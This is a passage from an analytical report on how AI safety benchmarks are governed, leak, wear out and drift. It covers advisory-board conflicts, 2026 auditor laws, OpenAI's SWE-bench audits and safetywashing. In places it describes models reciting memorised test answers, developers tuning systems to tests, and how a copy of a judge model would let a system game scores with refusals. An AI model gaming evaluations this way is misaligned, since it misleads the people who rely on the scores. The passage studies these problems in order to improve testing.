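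A recusal rule applies to one decision at a time. A member with a stake in an item declares it, leaves the discussion and does not vote. If a member advises a developer whose chatbot leaks personal data, she would step aside when the board discusses privacy but could still vote on items about weapons. Before leaving the privacy discussion, she could answer factual questions so that the board still benefits from some of her knowledge.

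Recusal also gives a vendor a way to remove its critics. It could hire the board's privacy expert for a short, well-paid review of its privacy probes and then point out that she has a financial interest in the category. Her absence, like an abstention, would lower the number of votes in favour. To prevent this, the founding terms could ban members from taking other work from the vendor. The chair or an outside ethics adviser should decide who steps aside, rather than the vendor, which has an interest in the answer. The terms should also set a minimum number of voters. If four of nine members have ties to developers of mental health chatbots, the remaining five should bring in temporary members before voting on suicide probes.

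### Reviewers from a small field

Both rules assume that a board can find enough qualified people without a stake. AI testing is a small field, and the people who can judge a benchmark have often helped to build one. BenchRisk and its top-rated benchmark, AILuminate, share an author, which MLCommons does not mention when it calls BenchRisk independent. McGregor and colleagues disclose the overlap. Their chart has an asterisk next to each of the three benchmarks that share an author with BenchRisk: AILuminate, its forerunner, and the social bias test BBQ.

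The asterisks let readers check for favouritism. BBQ and AILuminate's forerunner both scored far below AILuminate, which suggests that the raters did not simply reward their own work. Without the asterisks, readers would have had to compare the author lists of 26 benchmarks to find out which ones the raters had worked on.

But the choice of what to rate could also introduce favouritism, which an asterisk cannot rule out. McGregor and colleagues compiled most of their list of safeguards by reading benchmarks one after another and adding what they found. A benchmark with many documented precautions could therefore be the source of many items and then score points for them. For example, only AILuminate earned points for running design studies with potential users to learn how to present its results. The precaution is sensible, and other benchmarks could have contributed items in the same way,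 but an outside group might have chosen a different list or weighted the items differently. One way to test for favouritism would be to remove every safeguard that only AILuminate has and rank the benchmarks again.

BenchRisk also relies partly on the benchmarks' own makers. McGregor and colleagues confirmed the scores that the makers of three benchmarks entered themselves. They expect makers' own scores to replace the original ratings, and they will not ask for evidence. They argue that makers know details that outsiders cannot see, and that a claim in a research paper is no better evidence than a direct statement from the same people. Both points are fair, but a maker who exaggerates is harder to catch when no evidence is required. A library's board that worked this way would have to take the vendor's word that nobody had leaked the hidden set.

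Disclosures also tend to disappear when others repeat a result. The asterisk appears in the BenchRisk paper, but MLCommons' account has only the word "independent". A board's terms could require the vendor to disclose any conflict of interest whenever it advertises the board's approval. "Reviewed by an independent board" would become "reviewed by a board of nine, two of whom work for companies that we test". Customers would still have to decide how much those two members' jobs mattered.

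### Auditors under three laws of 2026

In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws that define independence for AI auditors. None of these laws is about a vendor's advisory board, but a vendor could borrow their wording.

California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and whether it operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses. The company may pay reasonable market rates for the assessment, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Designated organizations must report each year any changes in their funding that affect their independence.

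SB 813 could also bring test libraries to the agency's attention, because applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. Nobody has to hire a designated organisation, though. In a letter before the final vote, BSA, a software industry group, complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for applicants. The enacted text leaves most of that detail to the agency, so the standard of independence may not be clear until 2028.

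The other California law, AB 1405, regulates individual auditors and audit firms. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 they must join a public registry before selling audits that the law covers. They may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit, or take on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the enacted law mentions only the ban during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and join the company soon afterwards, provided that nobody discussed the job before the audit ended.

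Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay the auditor but not make payment depend on the results, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, adds that the auditor must get reasonably necessary access. The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer therefore keeps control of what the public reads, and an accurate summary could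 still leave out the auditor's most damaging example.

SB 813 and the Illinois act both ban fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors could also profit from leniency because it helped them get rehired. Suppose an AI auditor charges a flat $200,000 a year. A harsh report earns the same fee as a lenient one this year, but if the auditor loses the next four annual contracts because of it, the auditor forgoes $800,000. A vendor that copied these fee bans into its advisory board's terms would leave board members with a similar reason to be lenient, unless it also gave up the power to reappoint them.

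## How tests are refreshed, hidden and retired

A board that is independent of its vendor can approve a sound set of probes whose scores mean little two years later. In that time, developers train new models, sometimes on text that contains the probes, and people start using AI systems in ways the probes don't cover. The vendor therefore has to keep replacing probes and hiding the new ones from developers, which also hides them from most of the people who might spot mistakes in them.

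### Four ways a test wears out

Leakage happens when a test's questions or answers end up in the text that developers use to train their models. A model that has learned to refuse one exact request for a poison recipe gets a better score, but it may still answer the same request when it is worded differently. One of the five benchmark developers in *Between Rigor and Reality* argued that a prompt is valid only until someone shares it. He estimates an expiry date for every dataset he publishes.

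Developers can also tune a system to a test even if its prompts never leak. AILuminate's practice prompts, for example, come from the same pool as the official ones. A developer that obeys the ban on training on the practice prompts can still study its failures and adjust the system until the practice score rises. The official score will probably rise too, whether or not ordinary users are safer. Another developer in the interviews raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

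Nearly all systems may pass a saturated test because they really have improved, but the test can no longer help a customer choose between them.

Fixed probes can also become outdated as the world changes. One interviewed developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and another described online communities that invent new ways around safeguards. The interviewers also gave some developers a hypothetical case in which a benchmark of false health claims is already in use when people start spreading the claim that taking acetaminophen during pregnancy causes autism. A chatbot that repeated this claim to every pregnant user would keep its score, because no prompt in the benchmark covers it.

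| Cause of wear | What the scores show | Outside evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Better results on old probes than on new ones | Whether a model can recite the test |
| Tuning | Better results on familiar phrasing than on unfamiliar phrasing | The developer's training records |
| Saturation | Nearly every system passes | Whether the harm still happens in real use |
| Changes in harm or use | Nothing | Incident reports, user logs, people who know the field |

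A system may do worse on new probes than on old ones by chance or because the new ones are harder. Suppose it answers unsafely on 2% of 1,000 old probes and 5% of 1,000 new ones about the same topics. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, though it easily could with 100 probes of each kind. To check whether the new probes are harder, the vendor can run both sets on an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote either. If that model fails 8% of each set, the sets are about equally hard, and the newer system's developer has probably trained or tuned it on the old set. MLCommons lists a check for differences between old and new prompts among the precautions it adopted for AILuminate.

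### How much information a probe still gives

MLCommons wants to measure wear prompt by prompt with item response theory, a method behind standardised tests such as the SAT and medical licensing exams. A common version gives the probability P that a system passes a particular probe:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's general level of safety, and b is the probe's difficulty on the same scale. A system whose θ equals b passes half the time. The third number, a, is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. A probe with a high a separates slightly safer systems from slightly less safe ones, but when a is near zero, all systems get almost the same results.

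The information that the probe provides about a system is then:

information = a²P(1 − P)

It is greatest when the result is hardest to predict. The table shows one probe, with a = 1.5 and b = 0, as the systems tested become safer.

| System's safety level θ | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 |

For a system at θ = 3, a vendor would need 23 such probes to learn as much as one revealed at θ = 0. The information from separate probes adds up, and the standard error of the θ estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 of these probes, the standard error is 0.13 at θ = 0 and 0.64 at θ = 3. Two very safe systems could therefore differ substantially without the test results showing it.

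If a hard probe leaks and every new model passes it, its fitted difficulty b falls, and the probe looks as if it had always been easy. If the vendor holds b fixed instead, the models' θ rises and they look safer than they are. The fitted values alone are not enough to tell a leak from an easy probe or safer models.

Exam boards also have thousands of candidates from whom to estimate a and b. A safety benchmark might have 40 systems, many of them versions of the same few models, so its estimates will be much less reliable. Using a single θ also treats safety as one quality. Grok and Claude swapped places between a test of misuse and a test of hidden instructions, which suggests that safety involves at least two qualities. A vendor could estimate θ separately for each category, but would then have fewer probes for each estimate.

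### How MLCommons plans to rotate prompts

MLCommons says it will replace AILuminate's prompts based on their measured performance rather than on a fixed schedule or when staff have time. It will look for prompts that no longer distinguish between systems, that nearly every system passes, or whose results have begun to correlate. Correlated results can mean that two prompts are near-duplicates, or that a developer has trained its system to recognise a template they share.

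According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons will take the first replacements from AILuminate's reserve prompts, which it can also use to check for overfitting. A reserve is useful only while outsiders haven't seen it, and each rotation uses up some of it.

Retiring prompts one at a time can distort the whole set. In the hypothetical library of 12 categories with 100 probes each, suppose that 60 of the hate speech probes have saturated and the vendor deletes them without replacing them. Hate speech then accounts for 40 of 1,140 probes, and its share of the overall score falls from 8.3% to 3.5%, although nobody decided to give it less weight. MLCommons plans to recalculate the balance across the 12 hazards, difficulty levels and languages after every change, and to commission prompts to fill any gaps in the next round of writing. In the example, the vendor would commission 60 new, harder hate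 speech probes.

A prompt can have a low *a* value because it has worn out, or because the judge model cannot interpret the answers and scores them almost at random. The statistics look similar, but the second kind of prompt often concerns a borderline case worth testing. If MLCommons sends low-*a* prompts to human reviewers before deciding whether to retire them, it can avoid discarding useful prompts because of the judge's errors.

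New prompts make old scores hard to compare with new ones. AILuminate reduces this problem by grading each system relative to a reference system. If harder prompts raise the share of unsafe answers from 1% to 2% for both systems, the grade stays the same. This works only if the new prompts are harder for both systems to the same degree. MLCommons lets developers run retired versions for internal work, and researchers can publish results from a retired version if they also report results from the newest one.

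MLCommons has not yet published its thresholds for retiring a prompt, which it plans to set out in a forthcoming paper. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether it retired a prompt because the prompt had stopped working or because a sponsor's system kept failing it. A rule that retires prompts when they give little information would also remove some that nearly every system passes but customers still need.

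### What BenchRisk's longevity scores measure

BenchRisk, a framework that shares an author with AILuminate, tries to score how well a benchmark is protected against degrading over time. McGregor and colleagues matched its 57 kinds of failure with 196 safeguards and gave each failure a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgement. Each failure's likelihood starts at 1, on the assumption that it will happen unless somebody prevents it. Risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for how much its safeguards reduce that risk.

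One of the failures is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them adjust a system until it passes. McGregor and colleagues give this a severity of 0.8. AILuminate does not let developers run the official test on demand, and this safeguard cuts the likelihood by 0.7, from 1 to 0.3:

credit = (0.8 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56

WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test that anyone can run, gets no credit for the same item. A second safeguard applies only to the remaining risk. If it halved the likelihood again, to 0.15, it would add another 0.12 in credit. BenchRisk adds up the credits in each of five areas and converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

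On longevity, AILuminate scores 75 and ARC-AGI's private set scores 52. The other 24 benchmarks score 28 or lower, six of them score 0, and the median for all 26 is 5.5. ARC-AGI's public set scores only 9, although it belongs to the same puzzle series as the private set, so most of the difference comes from secrecy. McGregor and colleagues don't fault the low-scoring benchmarks. Academic researchers made most of these benchmarks, and their conferences encourage them to publish data so that others can repeat their work.

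A longevity score counts precautions and does not measure how long a test lasted. McGregor and colleagues tried to compare the two, but only seven benchmarks were old enough and had a human score to compare with. Systems improved more slowly on ARC-AGI's private set than on the other six, which fits the theory that precautions make tests last longer. But those puzzles may have lasted because they were hard for models of the time, and McGregor and colleagues call the sample far too small for conclusions. A vendor can reasonably use BenchRisk as a checklist to find precautions it has skipped, but the scores do not show customers that AILuminate will stay useful for 14 times as long as a typical benchmark.

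### Tests that nobody maintains

Most safety benchmarks have no rotation plan. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks published between 2018 and 2026. It classes the GitHub code of 137 (70%) as stale, along with the Hugging Face datasets of 96.

These figures show little activity, but that doesn't prove the tests no longer work. Solanke does not state how long a repository must go without changes to count as stale. An unchanged dataset can even help, because researchers can compare results from different years only if the questions stay the same. Still, the catalogue's busiest year was 2023, with 57 new benchmarks, and any prompts published then and left unchanged have had three years to leak.

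The interviews in *Between Rigor and Reality* help explain the neglect. Only the developer who sets expiry dates updated his benchmark regularly. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to maintain his, but he never found out whether anyone was using it and lost the incentive. Another said an update would require new data about mental health conversations, which he found hard to get.

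Five developers can't represent the field, especially as the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and social media. The interviewers asked mainly about changes in the meaning of harm and set leakage aside, though the developers kept bringing it up. People tend to describe their own work favourably in interviews, so four out of five is more likely to understate the neglect among these developers than to exaggerate it.

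A commercial vendor should do better on both counts, because its customers pay for updates and it knows who they are. The industry developers interviewed said that their internal tests changed constantly in response to user logs and complaints, and that they did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. But their companies rarely let outsiders see these tests. A vendor that sells to several such companies could ask each for a quarterly summary of new problems, without the underlying conversations, and pass the summaries to its board.

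Retirement is even less organised than maintenance. Programmers can mark abandoned software as deprecated to warn people to stop building on it. Benchmarks have no equivalent, and researchers go on citing them long after they have stopped being useful. *Between Rigor and Reality* proposes that universities and companies agree on conditions for retirement, such as saturation or evidence that real users now ask different things.

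### A developer audits the tests that grade it

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for two tests that the industry was using to score OpenAI's models. Although both tests are about programming, safety vendors can learn from them how much can be wrong with a respected test and who is in a position to find out.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a fix, which automatic tests accept or reject. OpenAI produced the set in 2024, after three software engineers had checked each of 1,699 problems from an older version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, covering the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of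 the 138. Many of the tests required a detail missing from the bug report, such as a particular name for a new function, so they rejected fixes that worked.

OpenAI picked the problems that its model kept failing, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little left to measure.

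The faulty problems also exposed a leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. A vendor could plant a few unanswerable questions in a knowledge test to detect leaks, since a system that gets them "right" must have seen the answers. This is harder in a safety library, where a refusal is often the correct answer and any cautious system can give it without having seen the test.

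OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of certain problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a bug report and the exact fix when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions had not revealed too much. The selected examples OpenAI published show that tasks had leaked, but it did not report the share of tasks that each model could recite, so the leak's effect on the scores is uncertain.

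OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and a few months later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so some of those may be broken as well.

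If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than about 70%. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes.

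OpenAI had a stake in these audits. A developer can gain from discrediting a test on which its rivals do well, and it has more reason to look for questions its models fail unfairly than for ones they pass unfairly. The first audit had this bias because it covered only problems that an OpenAI model often failed. The second also looked for tests that were too easy to pass. In OpenAI's favour, it named specific tasks that anyone could check, and it publicly reversed advice it had given months earlier.

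*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, offers some outside support. One writer there reports auditing the entire set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The figure is lower than OpenAI's, perhaps because it leaves out tests that were too lax. The writer told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

If a safety developer audited a library the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it would examine only the probes its system failed. It would find errors such as a travel assistant losing points for a permitted booking, but it would miss dangerous answers that the judge model had wrongly passed. A board should therefore have someone audit a random sample that includes passes.

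### Hidden prompts and outside reviewers

SWE-bench's problems were public, which let outsiders check them but also let models memorise them. A vendor that hides its probes can use them for longer but loses those outside checks. That loss could matter a lot, since experienced engineers checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release and at least 16% were still faulty. If AILuminate's hidden prompts had a similar rate of faults, few people outside MLCommons would be able to tell.

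MLCommons hides its judge models as well as its prompts because a developer with a copy of the judge could use it to check every draft answer and substitute a refusal for any that would fail. The system would get a perfect score, but users would still receive any dangerous answer that the judge mistook for a safe one. Ghosh and colleagues also say that errors by the judge are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in the scores, so the component that most needs outside checking is among the hardest for outsiders to see.

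Publishing a sample is a partial solution. MLCommons has released 10% of its practice prompts, or about 1,200. If these were chosen at random and an outsider found faults in 60 of them, the fault rate in the full pool would be 5%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. The outsider still could not tell MLCommons which of the hidden prompts to fix.

Even a careful vendor usually has to reveal its test prompts to the developer of a leading model, because testing the model means sending them to the developer's servers. Encryption protects the prompts on the way, but the developer's computer has to decrypt them before the model can process them, and the company can then store a copy. Having the questions without the answers is of limited use for a mathematics test, but it is often enough for a safety test, because the developer can train the model to refuse those questions.

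The vendor could send only a random third of its probes in each run, but the developer would still have received about 70% of them after three runs and 87% after five. Running the model on a neutral computer that the developer cannot observe would be safer. This is easy with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters. Other developers would have to hand over their parameters, which are their most valuable property. The remaining option is a contract that forbids the developer to keep the prompts. As a related precaution, AILuminate's questionnaire includes confirming with the developer's engineers that nobody will record the prompts.

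Some vendors add a canary, a unique string of characters, to their test files. If a model can later complete the string, its training data probably included the file. MLCommons did not add a canary to the first version of AILuminate. A canary would not reveal that a developer had saved the prompts from a test run, because the vendor would normally send the prompts without it.

An advisory board whose members sign a confidentiality agreement can restore some of the scrutiny that secrecy removes. Members could read a random sample of hidden probes on the vendor's own computers, without taking copies, and grade a few hundred stored answers to see how often the judge model is wrong. They could also inspect the contracts with developers, the list of people who have opened the hidden set, and the log of retired probes with the reason for each. They could use the log to check, for example, whether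 the vendor had retired mostly probes that its largest customer failed.

The board could publish the error rates, the number of probes retired in each category and its own objections without quoting any live probes. Members who work for a developer should not see the probes, since they could hardly forget them at work. Each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely. On a board of nine, the vendor could give each member a different sample, so that a leaked probe could be traced to one person.

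Retired probes are the easiest material for a vendor to publish. Releasing their text, stored answers and judge's scores lets outsiders check whether past results were fair. The vendor should first make sure that the live set contains no close variants. Toloka modeled thousands of AILuminate prompts on 200 examples, so one published prompt could reveal the pattern behind dozens still in use. A vendor with a library like that would have to retire every prompt based on the same example before publishing any of them.

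## How curators drift toward convenient tests

A vendor that retires worn-out probes also decides which disputed probes to delete and which new ones to write. Each choice can have a good reason and still push the library toward convenient tests. This drift has five main sources. Some probes are easier to write, and some are easier to score automatically. Customers want to pass, buyers prefer tests that rank systems, and risks that already have names are easier to test for.

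### Two years of small removals

Scoring is easy in eight of the hypothetical library's 12 categories. When a user asks for a working computer virus, for instance, almost any judge can tell a refusal from a dangerous answer. The other four categories, including privacy, are harder because the right answer depends on who is asking and why. Every category starts with 100 probes. Each quarter the vendor drops 2% of the probes in the easy categories and 15% in the hard ones, and replaces none of them. After n quarters the library contains:

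easy probes = 800 × 0.98^n

hard probes = 400 × 0.85^n

The last column of the table describes a system whose failure rates stay at 2% on the easy probes and 20% on the hard ones, assuming the vendor picks probes at random within each category.

| Quarters passed | Easy probes | Hard probes | Hard share of the library | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 400 | 33.3% | 8.0% |
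| 2 | 768 | 289 | 27.3% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 738 | 209 | 22.1% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 709 | 151 | 17.6% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 681 | 109 | 13.8% | 4.5% |

The failure rate falls by more than 40%, although the system has not changed. The privacy result also becomes less certain. Only about 27 privacy probes remain, so the margin of error around a 20% failure rate grows from 8 percentage points to 15.

Replacing the lost probes can make things worse. If the vendor keeps the library at 1,200 probes by adding whichever are easiest to write, the hard categories still shrink to 109, and their share of the library falls to 9%.

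Curators can drift toward convenient tests without acting in bad faith. The vendor removes about 410 tests in two years and might have a true reason for each: two judges disagreed, a customer found a mistake, or every system passed. An engineer who looks only at this quarter's list sees 15 troublesome privacy probes and removes them, though nobody has decided that privacy matters less than it used to.

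The 2% and 15% rates are invented. Drift occurs whenever a gap between the two rates persists, and any of the five pressures can cause such a gap.

### Probes that are cheap to write and score

A writer can write a one-line request for a stranger's home address in ten minutes. A ten-message conversation in which an abusive ex-partner coaxes the address out of an assistant might take five hours, because someone has to invent the ex-partner, the assistant's files and the point where it should stop helping. In 100 hours, a team could write 600 one-line requests or 20 conversations. A manager who asks for 100 new tests a quarter will mostly get one-line requests.

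Published benchmarks largely fit this prediction. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 143 (68%) rely on exchanges of one prompt and one answer, and 186 (89%) use fixed data. They describe current prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". In Solanke's catalogue, 165 of 195 safety benchmarks (85%) are in English only.

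These counts are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. English-speaking researchers would probably write in English even if translation were free. A fixed set of single prompts also has a scientific advantage, because other researchers can repeat the test exactly.

A board can counter this pressure by asking the vendor to set each category's budget in hours or money instead of number of probes. If privacy gets a twelfth of the writing budget, its writers can write a few long conversations without missing a target.

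Automatic scoring favours harms that leave a clear trace. A few lines of code can check whether an AI agent emailed a customer list to an outsider, but no simple rule can tell whether a chatbot spent an hour making a lonely user more dependent on it. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 28 score by fixed rules. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks (79%) use a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only measure. Fixed rules avoid the large swings Zhang measured when a judge model's instructions changed, but a vendor that insists on them will end up with few tests of manipulation.

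A convenient scoring rule can also reward the wrong behaviour. In R-Judge, models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A vendor can catch such faults before release by scoring a few dummy systems, such as one that refuses every request, and checking whether any of them outranks real systems.

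### What happens to disputed probes

A user might ask an assistant to help find an old school friend's current address, and may be planning a reunion or stalking someone. Two judge models disagree on whether an answer that suggests searching public records should pass. The vendor can pay people to settle the question, keep a noisy score, or delete the probe, which is the cheapest option.

Deleting disputed probes can greatly lower a category's measured failure rate. Suppose that 15 of 100 privacy probes are disputed, and that human experts would fail a system on 8 of those 15 and on 4 of the other 85. The system's true failure rate is 12%, but after the vendor deletes the disputed probes, the measured rate is 4.7%. The remaining probes are requests for help with acts such as hacking an ex-partner's phone, which nearly every system refuses. New disputes arise every quarter because new systems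 give different answers and new judge models score them differently.

Judges disagree most over particular answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models grade answers to 141 AILuminate prompts. He varied the wording of their instructions and how much randomness they used, and repeated every combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 gradings. The judges agreed about most items, and he puts the borderline cases, where they disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate, at 6%. But disagreement over which items were safe accounted for 43.9% of the variation in grades.

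If 6% is a share of the prompts, that result depends on eight or nine of them, so the exact percentage is unstable. A smaller follow-up gave 60.6% for three of the most advanced commercial models, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 23.8% for the original three judges. MLCommons quotes the range as 44–61%, which leaves out both lower figures. Messing is affiliated with MLCommons, whose benchmark he was studying. His more dependable finding is that item-by-item disagreement remained one of the two largest sources of variation whichever judge he removed.

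Wording made little difference in this experiment, which seems to contradict Zhang. But a language model wrote four of the five versions as close paraphrases of the original instructions, and Messing treats his estimate as a minimum.

In the same work, random variation in the grades was about 33 times as large for sex crimes as for specialised advice, so a rule that deletes noisy probes could remove a much larger share of the probes about sex crimes. In a separate test on 50 answers about state institutions, the judge models differed from the majority of nine human raters most often on the answers where the judges disagreed with each other. If the same is true of safety probes, a vendor that deletes disputed ones will raise its judge's measured accuracy without improving the judge.

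It is unclear how many vendors do this. MLCommons writes that benchmarks typically either keep such items with noisy scores or leave them "quietly excluded", but gives no count. *Between Rigor and Reality* cites Yu and colleagues' review as evidence that many benchmarks screen out borderline cases. The review itself is less specific and lists voting and agreement measures as the common remedies.

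A vendor may defend deleting disputed probes by arguing that they make comparisons between systems unreliable. Messing's study cannot settle this, because it measures how well judges label answers rather than how well a benchmark compares systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a later paper on benchmarks that use judge models, makes this point and separates the two statistically. A judge that happens to be lenient with one developer's style of answer will be just as lenient on the thousandth probe as on the first, so it helps to add judges rather than probes. A vendor with noisy comparisons should try a second or third judge before deleting anything.

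The vendor should publish each category's failure rate with and without the disputed probes, along with the number of disputes, so that the board can easily see a gap like the one between 12% and 4.7%.

### Customers who want to pass

Customers have more reason to report unfair failures than unfair passes, as do developers that audit the tests they are graded on. A vendor can therefore make its library less accurate even if it handles each complaint honestly.

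Suppose the judge model wrongly fails 30 of one customer's safe answers and wrongly passes 30 unsafe ones. The mistakes cancel out, so the published failure rate of 7.0% (84 of 1,200) happens to be correct. The customer complains about the 30 unfair failures, and the vendor agrees and deletes those probes, which is quicker than repairing them. The published rate falls to 4.6% (54 of 1,170), while the true rate on the remaining probes is 7.2%.

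To correct for this, the vendor could review one randomly chosen pass for every failure that a customer disputes.

There is little direct evidence of this pressure. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, one benchmark developer said that a good or bad safety score has no clear consequence, except that a company can say its product is fine. His impression was that companies often built and promoted safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. The factory audits in Gujarat are better evidence that inspectors become lenient when the companies they inspect choose and pay them, but those auditors measured smoke and did not choose what to test for.

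Customers can also exploit a noisy test by submitting several versions of a system and advertising the best result. Messing simulated a developer with ten versions, using data from a study in which judge models rated political views. The best score was on average 0.26 points too high on a 1-to-5 scale. Using three judges instead of one cut this inflation by 30%, and adding five versions of the instructions cut it by 46% in total. The size of the effect would differ for a safety library. But a vendor has little commercial reason to fix the problem, since three judges cost more to run than one and lower customers' best scores.

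### Ranking systems and catching failures

Buyers often use safety scores to choose between products, so vendors will prefer probes that some systems pass and others fail. A probe that every system passes doesn't help rank them and gives almost no information by the item response measure, but it may still detect a dangerous failure next year.

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts after the company had changed the chatbot's instructions. A test inviting chatbots to praise Hitler would probably have looked useless that spring, because nearly all the leading systems would have passed. Programmers keep such tests, known as regression tests, even after years of daily passes, because any change to the software might break something that used to work.

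A small number of such probes can be enough to catch a new failure. Suppose an update causes a chatbot to answer 10% of the requests for suicide methods that every system used to refuse. A library with 20 of these requests has an 88% chance of catching at least one failure, while a library with three has a 27% chance.

A probe can be useful for ranking systems but matter little for safety, or the reverse. Half of all systems might fail a probe that asks for a mildly insulting joke, which makes it excellent for ranking. Only one new release in 200 might fail a probe about suicide methods, but that failure could lead to a death. Yet Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

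The vendor could keep two lists of probes, one for the headline score and one for alarms. When a probe no longer distinguishes between systems, the vendor would move it from the score list to the alarm list, which it would run on every new release and report separately. The board would check that probes about severe harm always stay on at least one list. Alarm probes can leak too, so the vendor would have to reword them from time to time.

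### Safetywashing and the tests that followed

A vendor that chooses safety tests because they rank models consistently may end up measuring general ability. More capable models score higher on many different tests, so a safety test that depends on ability will rank models in much the same order as those tests do and look reliable.

In 2024 Ren, Basart and colleagues argued that many safety benchmarks had this fault. They called the result "safetywashing", meaning that ordinary gains in capability pass for progress on safety. A developer could train a larger model, do no extra safety work and report a better safety score. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites the claim as a reason to distrust safety benchmarks, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) repeats it, but neither paper tests it again.

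Later tests give more mixed results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks of the same capability gave similar rankings, but the correlation between rankings from two benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, was often close to zero or negative. This counts against the broadest version of the 2024 claim, because if all safety benchmarks simply rewarded capability, their rankings should agree. The disagreement could mean that the benchmarks are poor or that a label like "bias" covers several different things, and the paper does not establish which.

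*Safety, or Just Capability?* ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and measured each model's general knowledge with two exam-style tests. After controlling for general knowledge, it found no link between success at customer-service tasks and scores on any of the three benchmarks with enough data. With about 18 models, however, only a correlation of roughly 0.5 or more would be distinguishable from chance, so a weaker link could exist.

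The same work shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Among seven models, those that did better on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The strongest correlation, 0.72, was between AgentHarm and a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which is to be expected because both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

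*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, also concludes that capability and safety improve together only in part, and that safety training helped more than a general increase in capability would predict. Li and colleagues mention several benchmarks with early signs that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

The 2024 warning therefore seems to apply to some benchmarks but not all. A vendor can check its own library by publishing how closely each category's scores correlate with a general measure of capability. A strong correlation should prompt questions, but it doesn't by itself justify removing a category, because a model that understands medicine better may really give safer advice about drug doses.

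### Risks that already have a name

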